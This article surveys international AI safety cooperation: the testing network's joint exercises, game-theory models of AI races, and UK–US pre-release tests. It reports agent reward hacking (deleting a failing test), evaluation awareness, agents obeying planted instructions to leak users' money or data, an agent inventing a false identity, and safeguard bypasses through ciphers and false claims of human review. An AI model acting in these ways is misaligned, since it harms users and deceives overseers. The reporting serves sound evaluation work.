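# Shared international frameworks for AI alignment, safety testing and staged deployment

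## What is a shared international framework for AI safety?

A shared international framework for AI safety is a set of arrangements through which several governments work together to address the risks of advanced AI, usually with the companies that build it. It can include common tests for AI models, conditions that a model must meet before release, jointly funded research, warnings about serious incidents, and checks that the parties keep their commitments. As of early December 2026, no arrangement includes all of these, but there are many partial ones: a network of government testing bodies, agreements between pairs of governments, summit declarations, a European law, a new dialogue between the United States and China, and two United Nations bodies.

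### Basic terms

Suppose a company has just trained a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The company will want to know whether the model is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so it can report success is misaligned in a small way.

To find out, the company runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or will do under pressure from a determined user. Testers might give the model fifty known software flaws and count how many it exploits. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the model's full ability. A model that fails on one short prompt may succeed with better tools and a hundred attempts, so two countries can test the same model and get different results.

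Pre-release testing is evaluation of an AI system by a government or outside body before the public gets access. An AI safety institute is a government body that does this testing, whatever its current name. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The company may also have set a capability threshold in advance, a level of ability that triggers stricter safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harmful use or behaviour, such as a filter that blocks questions about growing a pathogen. In staged deployment, the company releases the model to progressively larger groups, perhaps a few hundred security researchers, then businesses, then everyone, with conditions to meet before each step. Once a company releases an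 open-weight model, it can no longer limit access in this way, because anyone can download the trained parameters and the company cannot take them back.

Some terms describe dealings between countries. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts outside its operator's control, for example when an agent escapes a test environment and breaks into someone else's server. Under mutual recognition, Japan, for instance, would accept a British test result as if it were its own. Verification means that one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement, for example by inspecting a data centre.

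### Legal forms and what a breach costs

Governments can write the same promise into very different kinds of document. The table runs roughly from the weakest legal form to the strongest.

| Form | Example | What follows if a party breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Embarrassment; no legal consequence |
| Company commitment | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Bad press; in some countries a regulator may treat a false public promise as deception |
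| Memorandum of understanding (a written agreement to cooperate that normally creates no legal duty) | UK–US agreement on AI testing, 2024 | The other side can stop sharing staff, methods or results |
| Technical standard | ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI, 2023 | Loss of a certificate or a customer; legal trouble only where a law or contract requires the standard |
| Regional law | European Union's AI Act, 2024 | Investigation, orders and fines |
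| Treaty | Council of Europe convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024 | Protest, suspension of the treaty, countermeasures; a court only if the parties have accepted one |

The order reflects legal rank, which is a poor guide to the consequences of a breach. A company that ignores the AI Act risks a fine, while a state that neglects the Council of Europe convention mostly has to explain itself to a conference of the other parties. No police force enforces agreements between states, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study, identifies this gap as the root of the difficulty in cooperating on AI. It nonetheless concludes that international law already obliges states to address the threat. Even if that is right, the duty is too general to settle which tests or limits states owe one another, and they would still have to negotiate those.

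### Why states might want one

The simplest reason for a shared framework is that harm from AI can cross borders. A criminal in one country can use a model from another to attack a hospital in a third, whose government may never have had a say in how the model was tested. The Bletchley Declaration called many AI risks "inherently international in nature", and few governments dispute this.

Another reason for a shared framework is to avoid duplicating work. Good evaluations need specialists, secure computers and access to the model, all of which are scarce. A model on sale in eighty countries doesn't need eighty separate tests of whether it can write malware, though it may well need separate tests in different languages. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) argues that evaluation methods should spread across borders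 because AI systems do. The institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which has ten members and does not include China.

This reason has limits. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says the UN should focus on problems that cross borders and leave to national governments what they can do themselves. Schüür gives the example of incident monitoring, where a shared system could spare each country from building its own.

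Among the reasons for a shared framework, theorists give the most attention to competition. A country or company that is careful on its own may lose ground to less careful rivals.

### The race as a game

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a payoff table before arguing against it. AGI is AI that at least equals the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Each cell below lists country A's payoff first and country B's second. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

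| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If country B is careful, country A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by racing. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a country that is certain its rival will be careful still gains by racing. Only something that changes the payoffs, such as a heavy sanction, would make being careful the better choice.

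Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff of a mutual race because haste makes a catastrophe more likely for the winner too. They also lower the payoff of racing alone because a small lead may not bring lasting dominance, especially if rivals can steal the model. They raise the payoff of mutual care because cooperation would reduce the risks of both AI and war.

| | B is careful | B races |
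|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by copying B. The outcome is stable if both sides are careful or if both race. Each side would prefer that both be careful but fears being the only one who is. Game theorists call this kind of coordination problem a stag hunt or trust dilemma. A sceptic can fairly object that raising the value of mutual care to 5 assumes that cooperation works, which is part of the dispute.

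In a stag hunt, if *p* is the probability that B is careful, A expects 5*p* from care and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so care is the better choice once *p* exceeds one third. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) values mutual care at 10, racing alone at 2 and a mutual race at 1, which lowers the threshold to one ninth. The wider the gap between the good outcome and the bad one, the less certain each side needs to be that the other will be careful, so verification could be useful even when it is far from perfect.

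Which payoff table applies depends on what states care about. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the prisoner's dilemma by setting country A's security payoff to *m*<sub>A</sub> − *ψm*<sub>B</sub>, where *m* is each country's AI capability and *ψ* > 0 measures the strength of their rivalry. If work on alignment slows capability growth, a country that pauses for safety loses relative standing, so every country drifts towards the least alignment it can get away with. The formula has no term for a disaster that strikes both countries. The paper justifies this on the grounds that defeat by a rival looks immediate while loss of control looks distant. This is a claim about how governments think, and their thinking could change.

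*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) brings the risk of disaster back into the analysis. It models two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly level, the prize for winning is large and neither fears losing control very much, racing is the only stable outcome. As the feared harm rises, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each state would pause if it expected the other to. If the feared harm is high enough, both pause regardless of what the other does. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard races to take advantage. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited at present but growing.

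*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that each choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. A disaster affecting both becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, "pacing" is the only one when it is high, and both are possible in between. Faster progress on safety widens the range in which pacing can hold but never eliminates the racing equilibrium. Capabilities that stay hidden until release make pacing harder, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest, but do not show, that the results might apply to the United States and China. If so, joint alignment research and shared testing would be useful strategically as well as technically.

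*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 338 participants chose repeatedly between a safe step and a faster, riskier one. Participants were more likely to take the risky step after their opponent had done so, and they also tended to take it when they were falling behind. This finding calls for some caution because it was exploratory, and the preregistered hypotheses, about the level of risk and personal attitudes to risk, were not supported. The risk also fell on the individual player, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would act if they risked a shared catastrophe.

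Different parts of AI safety correspond to different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and standard-setting to plain coordination, where it matters most that everyone picks the same standard. If this classification is right, a common test method should be much easier to agree on than a limit on how capable models may become.

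### The case against

The objection governments feel most directly is about sovereignty, because a state that lets foreigners examine its models may reveal more than whether it is complying. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on the arms control literature, argue that inspections must reveal enough to reassure the other side but not so much that they endanger the inspected state. They expect general controls on AI to fail this test because civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart, and they are hopeful only about a narrow agreement on superintelligence. Distrust of international bodies is another obstacle. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that persuading the US government to invest political capital in the UN would be "an extremely uphill task".

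Another concern is that delay would hold back the benefits of advanced AI, which may speed up medicine and economic growth. Some countries also gain more than others from a fast pace. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying that a one-sided moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". That is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a few weeks of testing that every competitor has to undergo. A subtler argument against delay is that alignment researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing frontier development slows safety work too.

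Critics also suspect that the rules would favor the leading companies. A large developer can spread the cost of a compliance team over billions in revenue and lend engineers to the committee that writes the standard, while a start-up can do neither. Fudenberg and Koh note similar warnings about government intervention to slow frontier AI development. The worry seems valid for any design, but it is strongest for rules that apply to every developer and weaker for rules that begin at a high capability threshold.

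### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

- 1–2 November 2023: 28 countries, among them the United States and China, and the European Union sign the Bletchley Declaration in Britain.
- 1 April 2024: Britain and the United States sign a memorandum of understanding on AI testing.
- 21–22 May 2024: Sixteen companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- 1 August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force, with its duties to apply in stages.
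- 5 September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature.
- September 2024: UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, which includes a pledge to cooperate on AI.
- November 2024: The Network holds its first meeting, in San Francisco.
- February 2025: The United States and Britain decline to sign the Paris summit's declaration.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
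- December 2025: The Network takes its present name, which no longer contains the word "safety".
- February 2026: India hosts the next summit in the series, in New Delhi.
- July 2026: Delegations from 163 countries attend the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, by Stokel-Walker's account.
- 23 July 2026: The AI Security Institute announces the Network's first guidance on best practice.
- September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for "pacing the frontier", and the heads of rival companies back the idea.
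- 20 September 2026: US and Chinese officials discuss an alert system for AI incidents, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.
- 26 September 2026: The two countries' agreement on an AI dialogue and an incident channel becomes public, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) among other reports.
- 17 November 2026: The Chinese chair of APEC's senior officials reports a consensus on AI among the Asia-Pacific group's members, in AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).
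- 24 November 2026: The next US–China round is still due that month, according to Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).
- Early December 2026: No public report has appeared that the round took place.

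## How do countries test AI models together?

Countries test AI models together mainly through the Network. Its members ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and in July 2026 they published their first guide to good practice. They aimed to improve testing methods, not to judge particular models, so they examined whether institutes in different countries could run the same test and get the same result, and if not, why. Every tested model they have named was already public. Access to unreleased models comes through separate agreements between pairs of governments and with companies.

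### The Network and its change of name

The Network grew out of a statement of intent that governments issued at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, according to EOC's *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. It had the same ten members then as it does now: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The launch included a joint statement on risk assessment and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*.

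The US AI Safety Institute was the Network's first chair. That same week, the trade association SIIA noted that the institute's future was uncertain, since it existed because of an executive order from President Biden and Donald Trump had just won the election. The institute survived as CAISI and stayed in the Network. In December 2025 it hosted the members in San Diego, where they changed the Network's name from "International Network of AI Safety Institutes" to its current one and Britain became coordinator.

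The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology says in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflects "evolving priorities" and a focus on keeping measurement science in step with the technology. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, linked the work to public trust and, through it, to AI adoption. There is a reasonable case for this approach, since governments that fear catastrophe and those that mainly want their hospitals to buy AI both need sound measurements, and can work together on them without agreeing on what to worry about.

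The new name could also mean that the members were backing away from safety as a goal. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* reports the change alongside the British institute's switch from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. The American account of the Network's purpose is more pointed than the British one. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI's stated aim is to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", which is an odd purpose for the Network if it is meant to be a neutral scientific group. It isn't clear from the public statements whether Washington pushed for the new name, so the members' work since then is better evidence of their goals than the name.

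### The pilot: one model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that at least two of these were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models. That didn't matter much, because the institutes were studying how they themselves carry out tests.

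On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British test and 89.9% in the Singaporean test. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the limit on how much the model could write and to how the software extracted the final answer. After correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2% with no change to the model.

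The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. This time the institutes varied their prompts on purpose. Britain gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The United States asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent longer refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. Each score is a fair measurement of the model under a particular prompt, so there was no bug to fix, but a regulator who saw only one score couldn't tell how much it depended on the prompt.

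Only the Americans ran the third benchmark, which covers fourteen languages. The model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

### How to read an eight-point gap

In a hypothetical case, institutes A and B each put 200 questions to the same model, and A reports 62% while B reports 70%. To compare these results, the institutes need to know whether the difference is real.

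For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the score, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That gives 3.4 percentage points for A and 3.2 for B. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.4² + 3.2²), or about 4.7 points. The 8-point gap is therefore about 1.7 standard errors, less than the 2 or so that researchers usually want before ruling out chance. With 800 questions each, the standard errors would halve and the same gap would be about 3.4 standard errors, which chance is unlikely to explain.

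This calculation wastes information if both institutes used the same 200 questions. Some questions are hard for the model whichever institute asks them, and that shared difficulty can't explain why A and B differ. Suppose the model was right in both runs on 118 questions, wrong in both on 54, right only for B on 22 and right only for A on 6. If the runs differed only by chance, the 28 questions with different results should split roughly evenly. The gap between the two counts would typically be around √28, or 5.3, but here it is 16, which is about 3 standard errors. Comparing the runs question by question therefore gives much stronger evidence of a real difference, even though the overall scores are the same.

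The improvement depends on how closely the runs agree. If the model's results had differed on 80 questions, split 48 to 32, the scores would still be 62% and 70%, but the gap would be only about 1.8 standard errors.

Comparing results question by question also helps to find the cause. Perhaps A's prompt asked for only the answer while B's encouraged the model to reason first, and most of the 22 questions need several steps. In that case, B detected an ability that A missed. Or perhaps A's software looked for a line beginning "Answer:", but the model often ended with a sentence such as "so it must be C", which the software marked as blank. Then A has a bug much like the one in the pilot. The totals would be the same in both cases, so testers need the logs to distinguish them.

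Even a very significant gap shows only that the two set-ups differ, not which score to trust. In a test of dangerous ability, the higher score usually deserves more weight, because a determined user will eventually find the better prompt too. This doesn't apply if the higher score came from cheating or over-tuning.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking,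 which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in every language, Japan repeated the Japanese ones and Australia repeated the Mandarin ones. Another AI model first graded each response as acceptable or not, then speakers of the language from the institutes graded it too, and the human grade was final when the two differed.

The graders accepted 85.1% of one model's responses on average and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't say which model was which. Results in other languages were mostly within 10 to 15 points of English. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of the jailbreak responses were acceptable for at least one model. On privacy, however, English trailed the best other language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

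The AI grader, or judge, was less reliable than the averages suggest. It disagreed with people on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and the rate reached 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. Those error rates are as large as the safety gaps the exercise was meant to detect, so a test graded only by AI could have shown a false gap or hidden a real one. The judge's most common mistake was to accept a response that opened with a warning but still gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a named person's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model mentioned legal concerns but also explained what the sample would need, and the judge accepted the response while the human grader did not.

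Other problems with the method were that each language was tested in only one run, most languages had few graders, and literal translation produced some strange questions. One prompt about violating the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made little sense to the Canadian team that graded the Cantonese answers, because the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

Britain led a smaller part of the exercise, focused on cybersecurity. France supplied its own test for this part, and Japan and South Korea translated material.

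### Agents: fraud, leaks and hacking

The third exercise moved from chat to agents, which are models that plan and use tools such as email or a file system to carry out a task. The members released the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). All ten members except the United States took part. The aim was again improving methods, "not ranking models", in the words of the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

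*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two unnamed models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was added to the list of languages, and Cantonese and Malay were removed. All the tools were simulated. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A few requests were innocent but risky, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them included a password.

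The larger, closed model passed 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23%. In the earlier chat exercise, the best results were around 99%. Not every failure was harmful, because an agent could also fail an innocent task by refusing it or using the tools incorrectly. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks ended in a failure to execute. The French team concluded that a single overall rate is "extremely difficult to interpret" and recommended a separate rate for each kind of situation.

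A model can also score well on safety because it is less capable, which could mislead a government that sees only the score. On leaks of sensitive information, the smaller model scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian analysts suspected that it was worse at following the planted instructions in Farsi rather than more careful. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

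Grading was harder than in the chat tests. Two AI judges disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and on as many as 41% in the worst language. The judges were usually too lenient, and they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, they treated a request to move money from stolen accounts as innocent. The human graders also disagreed with each other, for example about whether it is safe to send personal data to a doctor without removing the names.

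Some agents noticed that the set-up was artificial. One created a false identity, used it to apply for a US social security number, and then said that such simulations should be used responsibly. In the English tests, graders saw this awareness at least twice in the larger model and five times in the smaller one. The logs can't show whether those agents would have behaved the same way with a real form.

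Britain led the hacking tests, working with Australia and the European Union's AI Office. Two open-weight models, labelled Model E and Model F, tried 119 puzzles that required finding a hidden string of text. With the standard prompt, they solved about a tenth of the harder set and between 56% and 68% of the easier one. Doubling the amount of text each agent could process made almost no difference. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which alone caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

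The write-up is inconsistent about how temperature, a setting that makes output more random when raised, affected Models E and F. In the detailed results, raising it hurt Model E and barely affected Model F. The list of recommendations has the two models the other way round, and so does the official summary, the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. The advice to tune such settings for each model holds either way.

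| Exercise | Models | Who ran the models | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024: maths, reading, multilingual ability | Llama 3.1 405B | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Software |
| February 2025: safeguards in ten languages | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Singapore; Japan and Australia in one language each | One AI judge, then people |
| July 2025: agents, fraud and leaks | One closed and one open-weight, unnamed | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | Two AI judges and people |
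| July 2025: agents, hacking | Two open-weight, unnamed | United Kingdom, Australia, EU AI Office | Software; people and AI tools studied the logs |

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published exercises in a search up to October 2026.

### Who controls a joint test?

Adan and colleagues also worked out what each institute did in each exercise. Singapore and Britain led and ran models in all three. The United States helped lead the first, had a small part in the second and skipped the third, although the third still used American code for one of the hacking benchmarks. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise.

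Kenya's role grew during 2025. In February its staff graded and analysed answers in Kiswahili. By July they were writing their own tasks and tools, ten in all, on phishing, impersonation and other fraud. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules, using AI judges that were among the least reliable in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap" and argue that every participant should have direct access to the models and lead at least part of an exercise.

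Adan and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of this criticism. Public reports may leave out work that an institute did, and Canada, a rich country with plenty of researchers, may have been happy to specialise. Some division of labour is also the purpose of sharing. Members can borrow capacity too. Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises and, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), drew on researchers from the national science agency, a university and several outside groups. Control would matter more under mutual recognition, because a country that has never run a test has to take the result on trust and can't easily check a finding it doubts.

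### From consensus to a guide

By the end of the San Diego meeting, the members had agreed on eight principles, which the UK AI Security Institute published the following February in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. An evaluation should have a clear objective, and others should be able to repeat it. Testers should decide whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance and design the test to match. They should check the quality of their work, describe each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also state their uncertainty, show how the test relates to real use, and consider different languages and cultures.

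None of this is controversial, and most of it follows from problems in the exercises. The members left five questions open: whether every test should start from a theory of how harm would come about, what an institute with little money should do first, how much institutes can publish without helping people who want to misuse a model, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and filters, instead of the model alone. By July 2026 Singapore, Canada and France had each published an answer to one of these. Canada's institute argued for openness about aims and methods but would withhold biological and cyber test data, according to the AI Security Institute.

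The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the guide, *Best Practice*, the same month. It is for third-party evaluators, such as a firm that tests models for a bank or a ministry, and it covers only existing automated tests. Much of it builds on a draft by CAISI, so the American institute has influenced the text considerably despite missing the largest exercise.

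In the guide's first step, evaluators write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. Then they explain why the test is a good measure of that ability and what it misses.

Next, the evaluators choose the tests. They survey public benchmarks and read some of the questions themselves. A benchmark on which every strong model scores 95% is no use for comparing them, and if the answers are online, models may score well because they have memorized them. Evaluators should also ask whether automatic grading suits the subject, since it favours whatever a machine can score easily. If they use an AI judge, they should check a representative sample of its grades against human ones.

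The third step is to design the protocol, the full set of procedures for the test. The Network says scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings can differ, because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform worse. This distinction would have helped in the pilot. How far to standardise prompts and settings depends on whether the evaluator wants to compare models under equal conditions or find out the most that each can do.

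The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators try different prompts and settings. They never do this on the questions that will produce the final score, because that could inflate it. The Network suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. These proportions are a rule of thumb, and they would leave a small benchmark with few questions for the final score. If institutes A and B in the example above had kept a quarter of their 200 questions for the final score, each would have reported on 50, and a gap of 8 points would be less than one standard error.

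The remaining advice is about running and debugging the tests. Evaluators should label each version of their code, start with small trial runs, keep complete logs, and record the exact model, provider and settings. They should read transcripts, especially of failures, and report the uncertainty in their scores. They should also check whether the model cheats, for example by looking up answers online or deleting a test it can't pass, and whether the company hosting it is serving a degraded version.

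### What the guide leaves out

The Network says its guide does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results. The guide also leaves out agents, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards), assessments that need a subject expert, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. It does not cover open-world evaluations (a newer field) or propensity tests, which measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do.

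The last omission matters most for alignment. A capability test can show that a model knows how to break into a server, but not its propensity to do so uninvited because that was the quickest way to finish a task. Capability tests are still relevant to alignment, since a model that can't do something dangerous can't do it on its own initiative either. But they offer less reassurance as models improve, and none about an ability that a model already has. The July 2025 exercise, with its planted instructions and carelessly worded requests, came closer to addressing propensity than the guide does a year later.

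Propensity is also harder to test. A model that recognises a maths exam will probably still try to get the answers right, but a model that recognises a test of its honesty may behave better than it would elsewhere. The guide covers this problem, known as evaluation awareness, as one item in its section on debugging. It advises evaluators to report any sign that a model has recognised a test, and warns that a model may recognise one without mentioning it. The Network notes that measuring this unspoken awareness is still a research problem. Until it can be measured, two institutes could follow every step, get the same results and both be wrong about how the model behaves in use.

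Interpretation is missing for a different reason, which is more political than technical. The ten governments have not agreed on who decides whether a score, such as 70% on a hacking test, is a reason to delay a release, or on what the threshold should be. After the Seoul meeting in July 2026, the AI Security Institute announced that the members' next subject is agents. Guidance on agents would at least have to cover what a model does when it is free to act, and the third exercise showed that a test can easily fail to distinguish an agent that won't do harm from one that lacks the ability.

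## How do pairs of governments test models before release?

When two governments test an unreleased model together, each gets access from the developer. They divide up the work, run their own tests, and share the results with each other and the developer. Britain and the United States are the main example, and no other pair appears to have published a joint test of an unreleased model. Developers take part voluntarily. In September 2026, however, the White House asked American companies not to give British testers access to new models until US agencies had reviewed them, so British access depends on the US government's willingness as well as the companies'.

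### The agreements

The arrangement began with a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, agreed that their institutes would align their testing methods, share information about the capabilities and risks of models, and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. They also planned to explore staff exchanges. The memorandum couldn't give either institute early access to models, because companies own them.

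To test models before release, each institute needed its own agreements with developers. The American institute, now CAISI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These agreements cover testing before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies on voluntary access and has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

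### How a test proceeds

The developer first gives each institute access to the model, often in more than one version. NIST says developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. If the safeguards are on, a tester who asks how to grow a pathogen may get only a refusal, which shows that the safeguards work but not whether the model could answer without them. The tester also needs the version with safeguards on, to find out whether a determined user could get past them.

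The institutes then divide the work. In their 2024 tests, they agreed on broad subjects, and each used its own questions and tools within them. CAISI can also bring in specialists from other agencies and test in classified settings. This ability is the best argument for government testing, since specialists at a weapons laboratory can ask a model questions that a company isn't allowed to see.

Before release, the institutes send their findings to the developer, which can fix the flaws, delay the release or go ahead anyway. Neither institute approves or rejects a model. The institutes publish their findings last, if at all. In 2024 the public reports appeared about four weeks after one model's release and two weeks after the other's.

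### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The first joint test, published in November 2024, was of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The second, published that December, was of OpenAI's o1 and covered the same subjects except safeguards. The institutes compared each model with others already available. These are the hacking results from their two reports:

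| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public puzzles | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" level tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |

The two institutes got conflicting results for both models. Claude was slightly behind the best comparison model in the American test and ahead of it in the British one, while o1 was ahead in the American test and behind in the British one. Someone who saw only one country's result for o1 could have concluded that hacking ability had jumped or that it had slipped, depending on the country. Some of the difference could be chance, since o1's 10-point lead in the American test was only four puzzles out of 40, or about 0.9 standard errors if the runs were independent. The institutes also used different puzzles and set-ups, so the conflict doesn't mean that either made a mistake.

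In the American software test, Claude acted as an engineer trying to make another AI model better or faster. It scored 57% on average, against 48% for the best comparison model. Both institutes could get past Claude's safeguards in most cases. The American institute did so with jailbreaks that were already public. The institutes described their findings as preliminary and produced in a short period with limited resources, and they did not say whether either model was safe to release.

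### Flaws that companies say they fixed

By 2025 the institutes were spending more of their time trying to break safeguards, and their work was leading to changes in products. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws the institutes had found.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's product for carrying out tasks on the web for a user, and continued testing it after release. It found two security flaws that could be combined with hijacking, in which an attacker uses planted text to take control of an agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let the attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI focused on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen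 reports of weaknesses.

Anthropic let both institutes attack its classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content. Testers got past the classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and by disguising harmful requests with ciphers and substituted characters. Anthropic said that one attack led it to redesign part of its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that version of the attack.

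These accounts come from the companies, which choose what to disclose. But a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own product, and the descriptions are specific enough to be credible. They are better evidence that the arrangement works than the 2024 scores are, because the testing led to changes.

The public record for 2026 contains large totals but few details. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release evaluations. In May, CAISI put its total at more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Neither figure shows how many of the tests were joint or how serious the findings were.

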